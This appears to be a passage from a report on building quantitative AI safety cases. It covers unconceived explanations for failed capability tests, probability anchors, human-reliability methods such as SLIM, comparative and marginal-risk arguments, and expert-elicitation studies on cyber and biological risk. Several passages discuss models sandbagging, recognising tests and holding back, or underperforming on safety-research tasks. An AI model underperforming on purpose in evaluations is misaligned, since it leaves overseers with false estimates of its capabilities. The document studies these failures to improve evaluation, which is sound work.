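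Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their method gives only conditional beliefs, which rest on the temporary assumption that the truth is on the list. When a new hypothesis is proposed, they take it out of the catch-all, give it a prior probability retroactively and recalculate using the old evidence. Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that this loses the usual Bayesian guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and they offer a version that keeps a form of it. But a developer could not use a long-run guarantee to work out how large w is after one round of tests.

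### Explanations that earlier scientists missed

History gives some reason to take the catch-all seriously. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported well and that later scientists accepted. He infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too, and calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

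The pessimistic induction is an older argument that, since past theories failed, current ones probably will too. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends Stanford's version against the charge that it is a distraction and argues that it reveals something deeper about science.

We do not know how far this history applies to capability tests. Stanford writes about fundamental theories, whereas evaluators ask why one model failed one set of tasks, and they can change the model and try again. But evaluators have already found explanations that do not fit neatly into the 2024 cyber template. OpenAI's Astra did worse on work presented as safety research, apparently without a strategic motive, and other models lost points because they mistook what a test was measuring. A broad definition of under-elicitation would cover both, but evaluators who checked only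 their prompts, tools and training could have missed them.

### Is an unsuccessful search evidence?

A developer could ask independent experts to look for further explanations. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) argue in *The No Alternatives Argument* that failing to find any can count as evidence. They point out that particle physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism for decades before they could test it, because nobody had found another theory that fitted the data.

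Their proof concerns whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. It makes five assumptions:

- Once the number of alternatives is known, the failure to find one says nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
- The number of alternatives is independent of how difficult the problem is, where difficulty includes the researchers' skill and resources.
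- A larger number of alternatives never makes an unsuccessful search more probable, and greater difficulty never makes it less probable.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be adequate.
- For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller one makes both an unsuccessful search and an adequate theory strictly more probable.

Under these assumptions, an unsuccessful search for alternatives raises the probability that the theory is adequate, even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as that is not certain. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proves a more general version of the theorem that addresses the independence assumption. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof cannot convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept this kind of evidence.

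The theorem does not determine how much the probability rises. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that an unsuccessful search is also evidence that the problem is difficult, and may support this conclusion more strongly.

Suppose that after the failed test, the evaluators think there is a 50% chance that their list of explanations is incomplete and a 50% chance that any missing explanation would be hard to find. A search would find a missing explanation 90% of the time if it is easy to find and 10% of the time if it is hard. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the list is complete rises from 50% to 67%, and the probability that any missing explanation would be hard to find rises from 50% to 63%. A second unsuccessful search raises the probability that the list is complete only to 71%, because a second group would probably miss any explanation that the first group missed.

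The true explanation can be missing only if the list is incomplete, so after two searches the chance that it is missing is at most 29%. That chance could be much lower, since an overlooked explanation may be improbable, but the searches provide no evidence of this.

Tushar Menon has argued that the no-alternatives argument is significant only if its starting probabilities are set to implausible values. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary values are plausible in a successful research field. Dawid and colleagues suggest basing them on the track record of similar theories. If those theories have repeatedly predicted new results, that would suggest that the field's problems have few alternative solutions.

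For capability tests, the equivalent record would show how often a model failed a test for a reason not on the list and later turned out to have the capability. If this had not happened in 30 comparable cases, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 10%.

### Measuring misses without naming their causes

Evaluators can use positive controls to estimate the missing part of the likelihood ratio without a complete list of explanations, because every miss on a control counts, whether or not anyone can explain it. For example, if the scoring software rejects correct answers, the control models will fail too.

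But a new model may fail for a reason that did not exist in any earlier model. To apply the controls' miss rate to the new model, the developer must argue that the controls and the new model are alike in every way that affects the test, including ways nobody has listed.

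## How can comparison with a known reference turn a ranking into a number?

An anchor is an event, task or model with a known probability or risk, such as a positive control with a measured miss rate. Ranking an unknown quantity against an anchor gives a numerical bound. For example, if "the model has the capability" ranks below an event with a probability of 1%, its probability is below 1%. The anchor can be a game of chance, a task with a known failure rate, or a whole system whose risk people already accept.

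### Coins and wheels

The chance of ten heads in a row with a fair coin is 1/1024, just under 0.1%. An evaluator who thinks the capability's presence is less likely than ten heads in a row has committed to a probability below 0.1% without naming a number. To commit to a probability below 10⁻⁷, the yearly limit in Buhl and colleagues' example, the evaluator would have to think it less likely than 24 heads in a row.

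De Finetti and Savage gave an ordering a numerical scale by adding chance events like these. In 1970 the statistician Morris DeGroot instead used a point chosen at random on a line one unit long. The point has a 10% chance of falling in the first tenth of the line and a 0.1% chance of falling in the first thousandth. If someone can consistently compare how likely an event is with how likely the point is to fall in each such stretch, exactly one stretch is as likely as the event, and its length is the event's probability for that person.

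Decision analysts use this idea to interview experts. They show an expert a wheel with a coloured sector and offer a choice of two bets with the same prize. One bet pays if the event happens, and the other pays if the wheel's pointer stops in the sector. The analysts adjust the sector's size until the expert has no preference between the bets. The sector's share of the wheel is then the expert's probability for the event. An expert who prefers to bet on a 1% sector thinks the event has a probability below 1%, so a single choice is enough to give an upper bound.

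Evaluators have to make this comparison for all the dangerous explanations together. If they judge H2 (not elicited), H3 (sandbagging) and H4 (not captured) each less probable than ten heads in a row, the total could still be almost 0.3%. To keep the total below 0.1%, they would have to judge each one less probable than twelve heads in a row. Comparing "the capability is present" with ten heads is simpler, and it covers explanations that nobody has listed.

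These methods measure an opinion and add no evidence about the model. They make that opinion clearer, because "very unlikely" might mean 5% to one reader and 0.1% to another, while ten heads in a row means the same to both.

Very small probabilities are hard to judge in this way. On a wheel 30 centimetres across, a 0.1% sector is less than a millimetre wide at the rim, and a 10⁻⁷ sector about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Sequences of coin flips can represent such small probabilities, but ten heads in a row and thirteen in a row both feel like "almost never", although ten is eight times as likely. Evaluators also get little practice. They would need thousands of settled cases to learn whether events they put at 0.1% happen that often, and they may never find out whether a model that failed a test had the capability.

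Nuclear safety researchers faced the same difficulty in estimating how often plant operators make rare mistakes. *SLIM-MAUD* (Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues, 1984) reproduces an answer sheet on which every tenfold drop in probability takes up the same space, down to one chance in ten million. This spacing makes small probabilities easier to mark, but it doesn't help people judge how small a probability should be.

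Embrey and colleagues also mention methods that estimate the probability of a very rare event from those of less rare events it depends on. For H3, an evaluator might put the chance that the model has the capability at 10%, the chance that such a model sandbags at 10%, and the chance that a sandbagging model defeats the elicitation at 10%. The product is 0.1%, but each 10% sector is easy to see on a wheel. However, errors multiply too, so if each figure should have been 20%, the product would be 0.8%, eight times as high.

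### Comparing tasks in pairs

Tasks with known failure rates can also serve as anchors if someone can say how far the other tasks lie from them. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to calculate such distances from simple comparisons. Several judges say which of two tasks is more likely to go wrong. If they split evenly, the tasks sit at the same point on the scale. If 84% choose the same task, it lies one unit above the other, and if 98% do, it lies about two units above.

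Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952. Each task has a "strength", and the chance that a judge picks task A over task B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. If 75% of judges pick A, then A has three times B's strength.

The strengths describe how judges choose, so they don't show that A fails three times as often as B. Converting them to failure rates requires an assumption about how the two are related, usually that the logarithm of the failure probability changes linearly with position on the scale. A straight line has two unknowns, its slope and its height, so two tasks with known failure rates are enough to determine it.

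Both methods calculate distances from how much the judges disagree. If every judge puts A above B, the formulas place the two tasks infinitely far apart, so analysts have to set a limit by hand. A panel that unanimously ranks H1 (absent) above each of its rivals therefore provides no information about how far ahead H1 is.

*Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (Comer, Seaver and colleagues, 1984) compared this approach with asking experts directly for probabilities. The study, conducted for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, produced estimates for 35 tasks at boiling water reactors. The researchers converted the paired comparisons into probabilities using two or four anchors, taken from a handbook, simulator data or the experts' own direct estimates. The experts' judgements were consistent and the different estimates agreed fairly well, but the researchers preferred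 direct estimates because they were easier to collect and gave better results.

That finding counts against the view, reported by Ibeling and colleagues, that people compare probabilities more reliably than they estimate them. It is not decisive, because Comer and colleagues had no observed error rates for these tasks and could not check which method was more accurate.

### The Success Likelihood Index Method

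The Success Likelihood Index Method, or SLIM, starts from ratings of the conditions in which people work. Judges choose the factors that most affect a task and weight each one by importance. They then rate each factor in the actual situation from 0 (as bad as it could credibly be in a real plant) to 100 (as good as it could credibly be). The index is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its weight.

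Embrey and colleagues illustrate this with an operator who must notice that an emergency feedwater pump has failed and step in:

| Factor | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | 0.50 | 70 | 35.0 |
| Training | 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Time available | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Procedures | 0.10 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Index | | | 46.5 |

Embrey and colleagues point out that an engineer can tell which of two actions is more error-prone by comparing their indices, and that the order stays the same however the indices are later converted into probabilities. The engineer needs anchors only for absolute probabilities.

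Suppose the index runs from 0 to 1 and the logarithm of the failure probability falls in a straight line as the index rises. One anchor task has an index of 0.9 and a failure probability of 0.001, and the other has an index of 0.4 and a failure probability of 0.1. The base-10 logarithms are −3 and −1, so the logarithm changes by 2 over half a unit of the index, or by 4 per unit. For a task with an index of 0.7:

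log₁₀ p = −3 + 4 × (0.9 − 0.7) = −2.2

This gives p ≈ 0.006, or about six failures in a thousand attempts.

The answer depends heavily on the shape of the line. In their main example, Embrey and colleagues draw the straight line through the logarithm of the probability of success. With the same two anchors, the two versions give these failure probabilities:

| Index | Straight line in log failure probability | Straight line in log success probability |
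|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.04% | −2% |
| 0.9 (anchor) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.4 (anchor) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 158% | 15% |

Between the anchors, the estimates differ by a factor of about seven at an index of 0.7 and almost nine at 0.8. Beyond the anchors, each version produces an impossible figure at one end. Embrey and colleagues treat the right equation as an open empirical question and say that the method does not depend on the logarithmic one, but any converted number reported in a safety case depends on which equation was used.

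Extrapolation also magnifies errors in the anchors. Suppose the anchors are two error-prone tasks, one with an index of 0.4 and a 10% failure probability, the other with an index of 0.5 and a 4% failure probability. Extending the failure line to an index of 0.9 gives an estimate of 0.1%. If the second anchor's failure probability is really 5%, the estimate triples to 0.3%.

### How well the method did in tests

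In a pilot experiment with six tasks, the index correlated at 0.98 with the logarithm of the success probability. Embrey and colleagues then ran a larger test, in which eight judges assessed 21 tasks with known error rates. A perfect method would give a correlation of −1 between the index and the logarithm of the failure probability. The result was −0.47, weak enough that it could be due to chance. The judges had set one group of weights for each broad category of task, and the researchers suspected that these weights did not fit. When they weighted all factors equally, the correlation strengthened to −0.60. It reached −0.71 after they removed three tasks whose descriptions gave the judges too little information.

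Those correlations support a link between index and error rate, but the researchers made both changes after seeing the first result, so −0.71 may overstate its strength. Two anchors also turned out to be too few. When Embrey and colleagues used only the most and least error-prone tasks as anchors, the converted probabilities did not correlate significantly with the observed ones. The least error-prone task lay far from the line that fitted the others. Analysts cannot detect such an outlier with only two anchors, because a straight line fits any two points exactly.

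The researchers then fitted a line to all 18 remaining tasks. The estimates for 12 of them came within about a factor of three of the observed rates, although this was a generous test because the same 18 tasks had determined the line. The rarest error, a missing soldered joint on an assembly line, had an observed rate of 0.005% and an estimated rate of 0.11%, about 22 times too high. The line gave another task a failure probability of 110%. Underestimates are more dangerous in a safety case, and the estimate for one task was only 2.3% when people had failed at it in 47 of 160 attempts, or 29%.

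In a later field study, judges assessed eight operator actions in severe reactor accidents. No tasks with known failure rates were available, so the judges estimated the failure probability directly for the best and worst credible conditions, and these two estimates became the ends of the scale:

p = (best-case probability)^(index/100) × (worst-case probability)^(1 − index/100)

For one action, the seven judges' best-case failure probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000. At an index of 80, the lowest pair of endpoints gives a failure probability of 0.004% and the highest gives 0.13%, so the choice of endpoints alone can change the estimate by a factor of 32. The group eventually agreed on endpoints of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The judges had considerable confidence in the results, but the researchers had too little data on such rare events to check them.

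An anchor estimated by experts is only as good as their estimate. *Quantification of Human Error Rates Using a SLIM Based Approach* allows anchor tasks whose error rates are "known" or merely "accepted", and an accepted rate could be a convention that nobody has measured. *BN-SLIM* also criticizes SLIM for relying extremely heavily on experts for the weights and ratings, and for ignoring dependence between the tasks that make up an operation.

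A developer could try something similar with capability tests. Evaluators would rate each test campaign on factors such as the testers' skill, the realism of the tasks and the amount of fine-tuning. Campaigns with known miss rates on positive controls would serve as anchors, and the line would give the miss rate of a new campaign. But most anchors would have far too few control runs to establish a miss rate as low as 0.1%, so the developer would have to extend the line far beyond them.

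### Systems whose risk people already accept

A developer can also compare the whole system with an existing one. Lee and colleagues call this a comparative argument and give the example that a system's misclassification rate "is not higher than that of the human baseline at 95% confidence". They say that when nobody can quantify absolute safety, a developer can instead claim that the system is at least as safe as its predecessor or another comparator.

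Railway engineers have long used this reasoning. Under a French principle, *globalement au moins équivalent*, a new transport system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. It may be less safe in one respect if it makes up for this in another. The European Union's 2013 regulation on railway risk assessment also lets engineers assess a new system by comparing it with a reference system. They must show that the reference has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval. The new system must also have similar functions and interfaces, and operate under similar conditions.

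If the reference system's risk is at most B and the new system's risk is no higher, then the new system's risk is also at most B. Both premises are harder to support for an AI model than for a train.

Someone must first have put an upper bound on the reference's risk. By the rule of three, a train-control system that has completed three million journeys without a fatal failure has a 95% upper limit of about one such failure per million journeys. By the same rule, an AI model that has been on the market for one year without causing a catastrophe has an upper limit of about three catastrophes a year. People may have accepted that model, but its record is almost no evidence that its rate of catastrophes is below 10⁻⁷ a year.

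Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often rely on a baseline without stating how well established the baseline's own safety is. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a related gap in the safety frameworks that at least 12 AI companies had published or announced. It finds no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or for linking capabilities to those levels.

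The risk must also rise with what the evaluators measure. Otherwise a model could score no higher than the reference and still be more dangerous. Suppose an accepted model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks and a new model solves 38%. The new model may be slightly weaker, but H2, H3 or H4 could also explain its lower score.

Comparison helps because errors that affect both models equally cancel out. If the evaluators' tools bring out 80% of each model's ability, the scores still rank the models correctly. The error does not cancel if only the new model recognises the test and holds back. Newer models tend to be better at recognising tests, so the comparison is likely to underestimate the new model's capability relative to the reference.

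Finally, the two systems must operate in the same setting, with similar users, tools, safeguards and amounts of use. Suppose the limit is 0.001 successful attacks a year on average, and the reference model, with a million users, leads to 0.0001. A new model with the same risk per user but 20 million users would lead to 0.002, twice the limit.

### Marginal risk

For AI models, the comparison often concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by existing tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, under which the company's risk assessment also considers the "marginal capability uplift" a model provides over available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

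If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one prevents little harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning for models that only reproduce cheap and accessible capabilities. It proposes the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below them. A ranking is therefore useful for deciding where to spend effort.

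A limit on total risk requires more:

total risk = risk from existing tools + risk the new model adds

As an invented example, suppose existing tools create a 2% chance of a serious attack on a power grid each year, and a new model would raise it to 2.05%. If the limit is 0.1% a year, the added risk of 0.05 percentage points is below it, but the total risk is about twenty times the limit. Which figure matters depends on whether the limit applies to the risk the developer adds or to the total risk the public faces. The developer also needs evidence for the 0.05 figure, and knowing that the new model is "only slightly better" than existing tools doesn't provide it.

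*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations do not even systematically compare models' capabilities with those of existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm an open-weight model could cause later. Users can keep fine-tuning the model and giving it new tools afterwards.

The baseline can also change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that Microsoft's approach makes its risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. If a competitor releases a dangerous open-weight model, the marginal risk of Microsoft's next model falls, even though that model is the same and the public is in more danger.

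### A chain of small steps

Suppose a developer has somehow shown that its first model carries a risk of 0.01%, against a limit of 0.1%. It has room for a tenfold increase. Each later model is only slightly riskier than the one before, and the developer approves it on that basis. The room runs out as follows:

| Largest increase in risk per release | Releases that stay within the limit | Possible risk after one more release |
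|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 0.108% |
| 25% | 10 | 0.116% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.114% |
| 100% | 3 | 0.16% |

A developer that releases a model every two months, each up to 25% riskier than the last, could exceed the limit in 22 months without approving a large increase in risk at any one release. This problem matters for companies such as Anthropic that compare new models with their own earlier ones.

A slightly more capable model may also be much riskier. If the risk grows tenfold for every ten points on a test, a gain of two points raises it by 58%, and five such gains raise it tenfold, which uses up the whole margin. A developer that knows only the order of the models, or only the gaps between their scores, cannot tell how fast the risk is growing.

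The margin can shrink even when tests find no difference between a model and its predecessor. Suppose each produces 10 harmful outputs in 1,000 trials. Because of sampling error, the new model's true rate could be about 0.7 percentage points higher, at 95% confidence. The new model then becomes the reference for the next comparison. Medical researchers call the same problem "biocreep", in which successive drugs can get gradually worse even though trials show that each is not much worse than the last.

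Several companies can create such a chain together. If each release adds at most 10% to the risk from the best available tools, every company can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the total can rise tenfold within 25 releases. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that most companies' frameworks compare new models with the current state of the art, which can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. It attributes part of the problem to using earlier AI systems as the baseline instead of humans or non-AI tools.

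Developers can stop the drift by comparing every model with the same original reference and adding up the permitted increases. The cybersecurity apprentice in Goemans and colleagues' template is one such reference, because it stays the same when another company releases a model. But the apprentice represents a level of skill, so the developer still has to estimate how much harm would follow if many more people had that skill.

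## How accurate are the probabilities that experts give?

Anchors and positive controls with well-measured rates are scarce, so numerical estimates of AI risk have to rely heavily on people's judgement. Intelligence analysts face a similar problem when they have to tell a government the probability of each of several explanations for the same evidence. Many learn a method that ranks the explanations, and researchers have compared its results with known answers.

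### Ranking explanations by the evidence against them

The former CIA officer Richards Heuer developed this method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rates every cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

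Suppose the evaluators in the cyber example have three items of evidence: the low score, a lack of improvement after fine-tuning, and one transcript in which the model nearly built a working exploit. They might rate these items 2, 2 and −1 for H1 (absent), and 1, 0 and 0 for H4 (not captured). H4 would then rank first because nothing counts against it, although two of the three items fit H1 better. Analysts using the method are also supposed to drop evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well. All four hypotheses predict a low score, so the evaluators would probably drop it. The grid also has no place for prior odds.

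Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half, chosen at random, had half a day of training in the method and then used it, while the others worked as they liked. All 50 judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the traits are independent, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 46% for the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

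The analysts wrote down their reasoning and conclusions, and then stated a probability for each tribe:

| | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Picked the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Average error per tribe | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |

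The training did not improve the rankings or the probabilities. The trained group's larger errors could be due to chance, but the difference in the use of population shares is too large for that. Ignoring those shares led to large errors. The man's traits fit Acanda and Conda about equally well, and Conda is nearly six times as probable only because it is six times as large. An analyst who looked only at the traits would give each of the two tribes about one chance in three. Evaluators make the same mistake when they infer a probability from a failed test without considering prior odds.

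The training did help the analysts judge how useful each trait was. The trained group's ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the others. But trained analysts who judged usefulness well were hardly more accurate about the tribes. Dhami and colleagues also found that only five of the 25 trained analysts counted only contradicting evidence, as the method requires. The experiment therefore tested the method as people use it, which may differ from how Heuer designed it.

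### Repairing the probabilities afterwards

Four probabilities that add up to 177% cannot all be right, and statisticians can correct this without knowing the answer. They look for the closest set of probabilities that adds up to 100%. If an analyst gives 50%, 40%, 35% and 35%, the total is 160%, so they take 15 points off each and get 35%, 25%, 20% and 20%. They can then average the corrected figures across analysts. In the tribe experiment this helped a great deal:

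| | Average error per tribe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| One analyst, as stated | 23 |
| One analyst, corrected to add up to 100% | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
| Average of all 50 analysts, corrected | 9 |

The fourth row shows that the average analyst's figures, even after correction, were slightly less accurate than ignoring the evidence and giving every tribe 25%. Averaging all 50 analysts' figures was more accurate than giving every tribe 25%, and larger groups also ranked the tribes more accurately, so the analysts shared some knowledge that their individual errors had hidden. Averaging cannot remove an error that most of a panel shares, such as overlooking the same explanation.

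Even the best result here was off by nine percentage points, and a developer who claims a risk of 0.1% needs to be far more accurate. The comparison is a little unfair, because a nine-point error is less serious around 46% than around 0.1%. But the task was also much easier than making a safety case, because the analysts had a complete list of hypotheses, accurate evidence and a percentage for every trait.

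The way researchers asked the question changed the answers too. When they asked only whether the man came from one of the two friendly tribes or one of the two hostile ones, the two probabilities added up to 98% in the untrained group and 95% in the trained one. Psychologists call the excess that appears with a longer list the unpacking effect. It suggests that a panel assessing H2, H3 and H4 one at a time will give a higher total than a panel assessing "the capability is present", although both are estimating the same thing. A careful facilitator would ask both questions and have the experts reconcile their answers.

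### Protocols for asking experts

Structured protocols are meant to prevent some of these errors while the experts are still answering. The oldest is the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Experts answer separately, see the others' answers without names, and revise their own figures. This makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the rest.

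The IDEA protocol, a newer variant that researchers have used for AI risk, has four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert reads the material and makes a private first estimate.
2. **Discuss.** The experts compare their estimates and reasons with a moderator's help. They share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, but do not have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert makes a private final estimate.
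4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

The Sheffield protocol requires the experts to agree on one probability distribution. They first judge the quantity separately, and then a facilitator leads a discussion. The distribution they settle on should be the one that a rational and impartial observer would hold after listening to them, so they can agree on it while keeping their own opinions.

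These three protocols improve the conditions for good judgement but do not measure whether the experts have it. Roger Cooke's "classical model" measures this with seed questions from the experts' own field. The organisers know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not know them. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true figure has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

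Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have one true answer below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest value. The calibration score is the probability that someone with accurate percentages would deviate at least as far from this pattern by chance. An expert who matches the pattern exactly scores 1. An expert with two answers beyond each end and eight in each middle range scores 0.62. With four beyond each end, the score drops to 0.006, so an expert whose 90% ranges miss eight times out of 20 scores about a hundredth as much as one whose ranges miss four times.

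An expert could get a perfect calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke adds an information score that rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight. The organisers use these weights to average the experts' answers to the questions of interest.

Weights that fit the seed questions well might fail on new ones. Abigail Colson and Cooke checked this in 2017 with data from 33 studies, calculating the weights from 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. The weighted average did better than a plain one in 26 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. The gain came from narrower ranges, since plain averages were better calibrated on the held-out questions. This tradeoff is a problem for a safety case, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the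 dangerous values.

### Why AI risk has few seed questions

Cooke's method works best where outcomes are regularly observed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes how little evidence of this kind exists for AI. Actuaries can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that risk models are meant to anticipate have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Even in cybersecurity, which has the most data, sources differ widely in their estimates of damage, and the usual databases of software flaws do not record whether an attacker used AI.

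Organisers could write seed questions whose answers will become known, such as next year's benchmark scores or the result of a trial. But they would then have to assume that an expert who predicts these well also predicts catastrophes well. Twenty questions would also be far too few to check an expert's probabilities near 0.1%.

### From a benchmark to a probability

The first attempts to apply such protocols to AI concerned cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to study one step of an imagined attack, in which a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large American company must create and install working malware. Professional forecasters had given the group a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. The experts estimated how much a language model would raise that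 chance.

The experts based their answers on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles with a record of how quickly the fastest human team solved each one. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked what the group's chance would be if this were the hardest puzzle its model could solve. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question.

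With the models of the time, the experts thought the chance would rise from 25% to between 30% and 35%. With a model that could solve the whole benchmark, they put it between 40% and 65%. Much of this range came from disagreement between the two discussion groups. For a puzzle that took the fastest human team about four hours, the members of one group who answered gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two who answered in the other group each gave 33%. One group expected the model to add about four times as much to the chance as the other did.

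Both groups thought that a model able to solve harder puzzles would help criminals more, but they disagreed about what the puzzles measure. The first group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model with that skill would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development involves many connected problems and that a model good at isolated puzzles would contribute little. Running the model on more puzzles would not settle this disagreement, which is about H4. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may be about which measurements matter, and they recommend testing people's performance with and without a model.

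The protocol caught some errors. On the easiest puzzle, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30% after discussion. But each group had only 15 minutes per puzzle, and some participants felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimate every time.

### Whole risk models

SaferAI, the organisation behind that pilot, went on to estimate the yearly damage from complete attacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The method multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage if it does. Experts first estimate these for attackers without AI, then estimate how much a model with given benchmark scores would change them. They give a most likely value and a range for each. A computer draws thousands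 of random values from these ranges and multiplies them, which produces a range for the yearly damage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this to several cyber scenarios. Only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. The scenarios needed thousands of estimates, so the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five invented experts. One human expert reviewed the simulated estimates of how much AI would help attackers, looking for implausible ones.

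Using language models to simulate experts is cheap, but nobody knows how accurate the simulated experts are about AI risk. Jackson and colleagues cite work in which the simulated experts' estimates were consistent with one another and moved in plausible directions, but note that this does not show that the absolute figures are right. They also consider it circular to use language models to estimate the danger of language models, especially if later models can detect that they are taking part in a risk assessment.

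Even if experts estimate the chance of success at each step of an attack correctly, combining their estimates can give the wrong total. Most current risk models treat the steps as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has three steps, and experts think a new model is equally likely to be weak, with a 10% chance of success at each step, or strong, with a 50% chance. The average chance per step is 30%. Multiplying three of these averages gives 2.7%, which is less than half the correct figure of 6.3%, the average of 0.1% for the weak model and 12.5% for the strong one.

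Scenario models also cover only the attacks that someone chose to model. The participants in the 2026 workshop therefore thought that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds on risk, whereas a safety case needs an upper bound.

In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues see more promise in running several risk models side by side. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but both show that one safeguard would reduce it more than another. They argue that such agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy, which is a good reason to trust a ranking when choosing between safeguards. They also accept that setting or enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious upper estimates, which agreement about the order of safeguards doesn't provide.

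### Forecasts of biological risk

The largest studies of this kind concern biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. In the influenza scenario, the estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders.

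Most participants expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Their forecasts were therefore off by more than five years, on a development that the experts estimated would make the epidemic five times as likely. A developer relying on the 0.3% estimate would have been using a number whose main assumption was already false.

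A later study by the same institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared forecasts with the outcome of an experiment, which is rare in this field. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts. In the experiment, a non-profit laboratory, Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

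| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the models made no detectable difference. The forecasters who knew the most about virology were furthest off, though the groups are small enough that this could be partly luck. Experts overestimated AI here, but in the earlier study they underestimated how soon it would pass a written test, so a developer can't correct expert forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction. The trial tested mid-2025 models, so its result doesn't put an upper limit on what later models can do.

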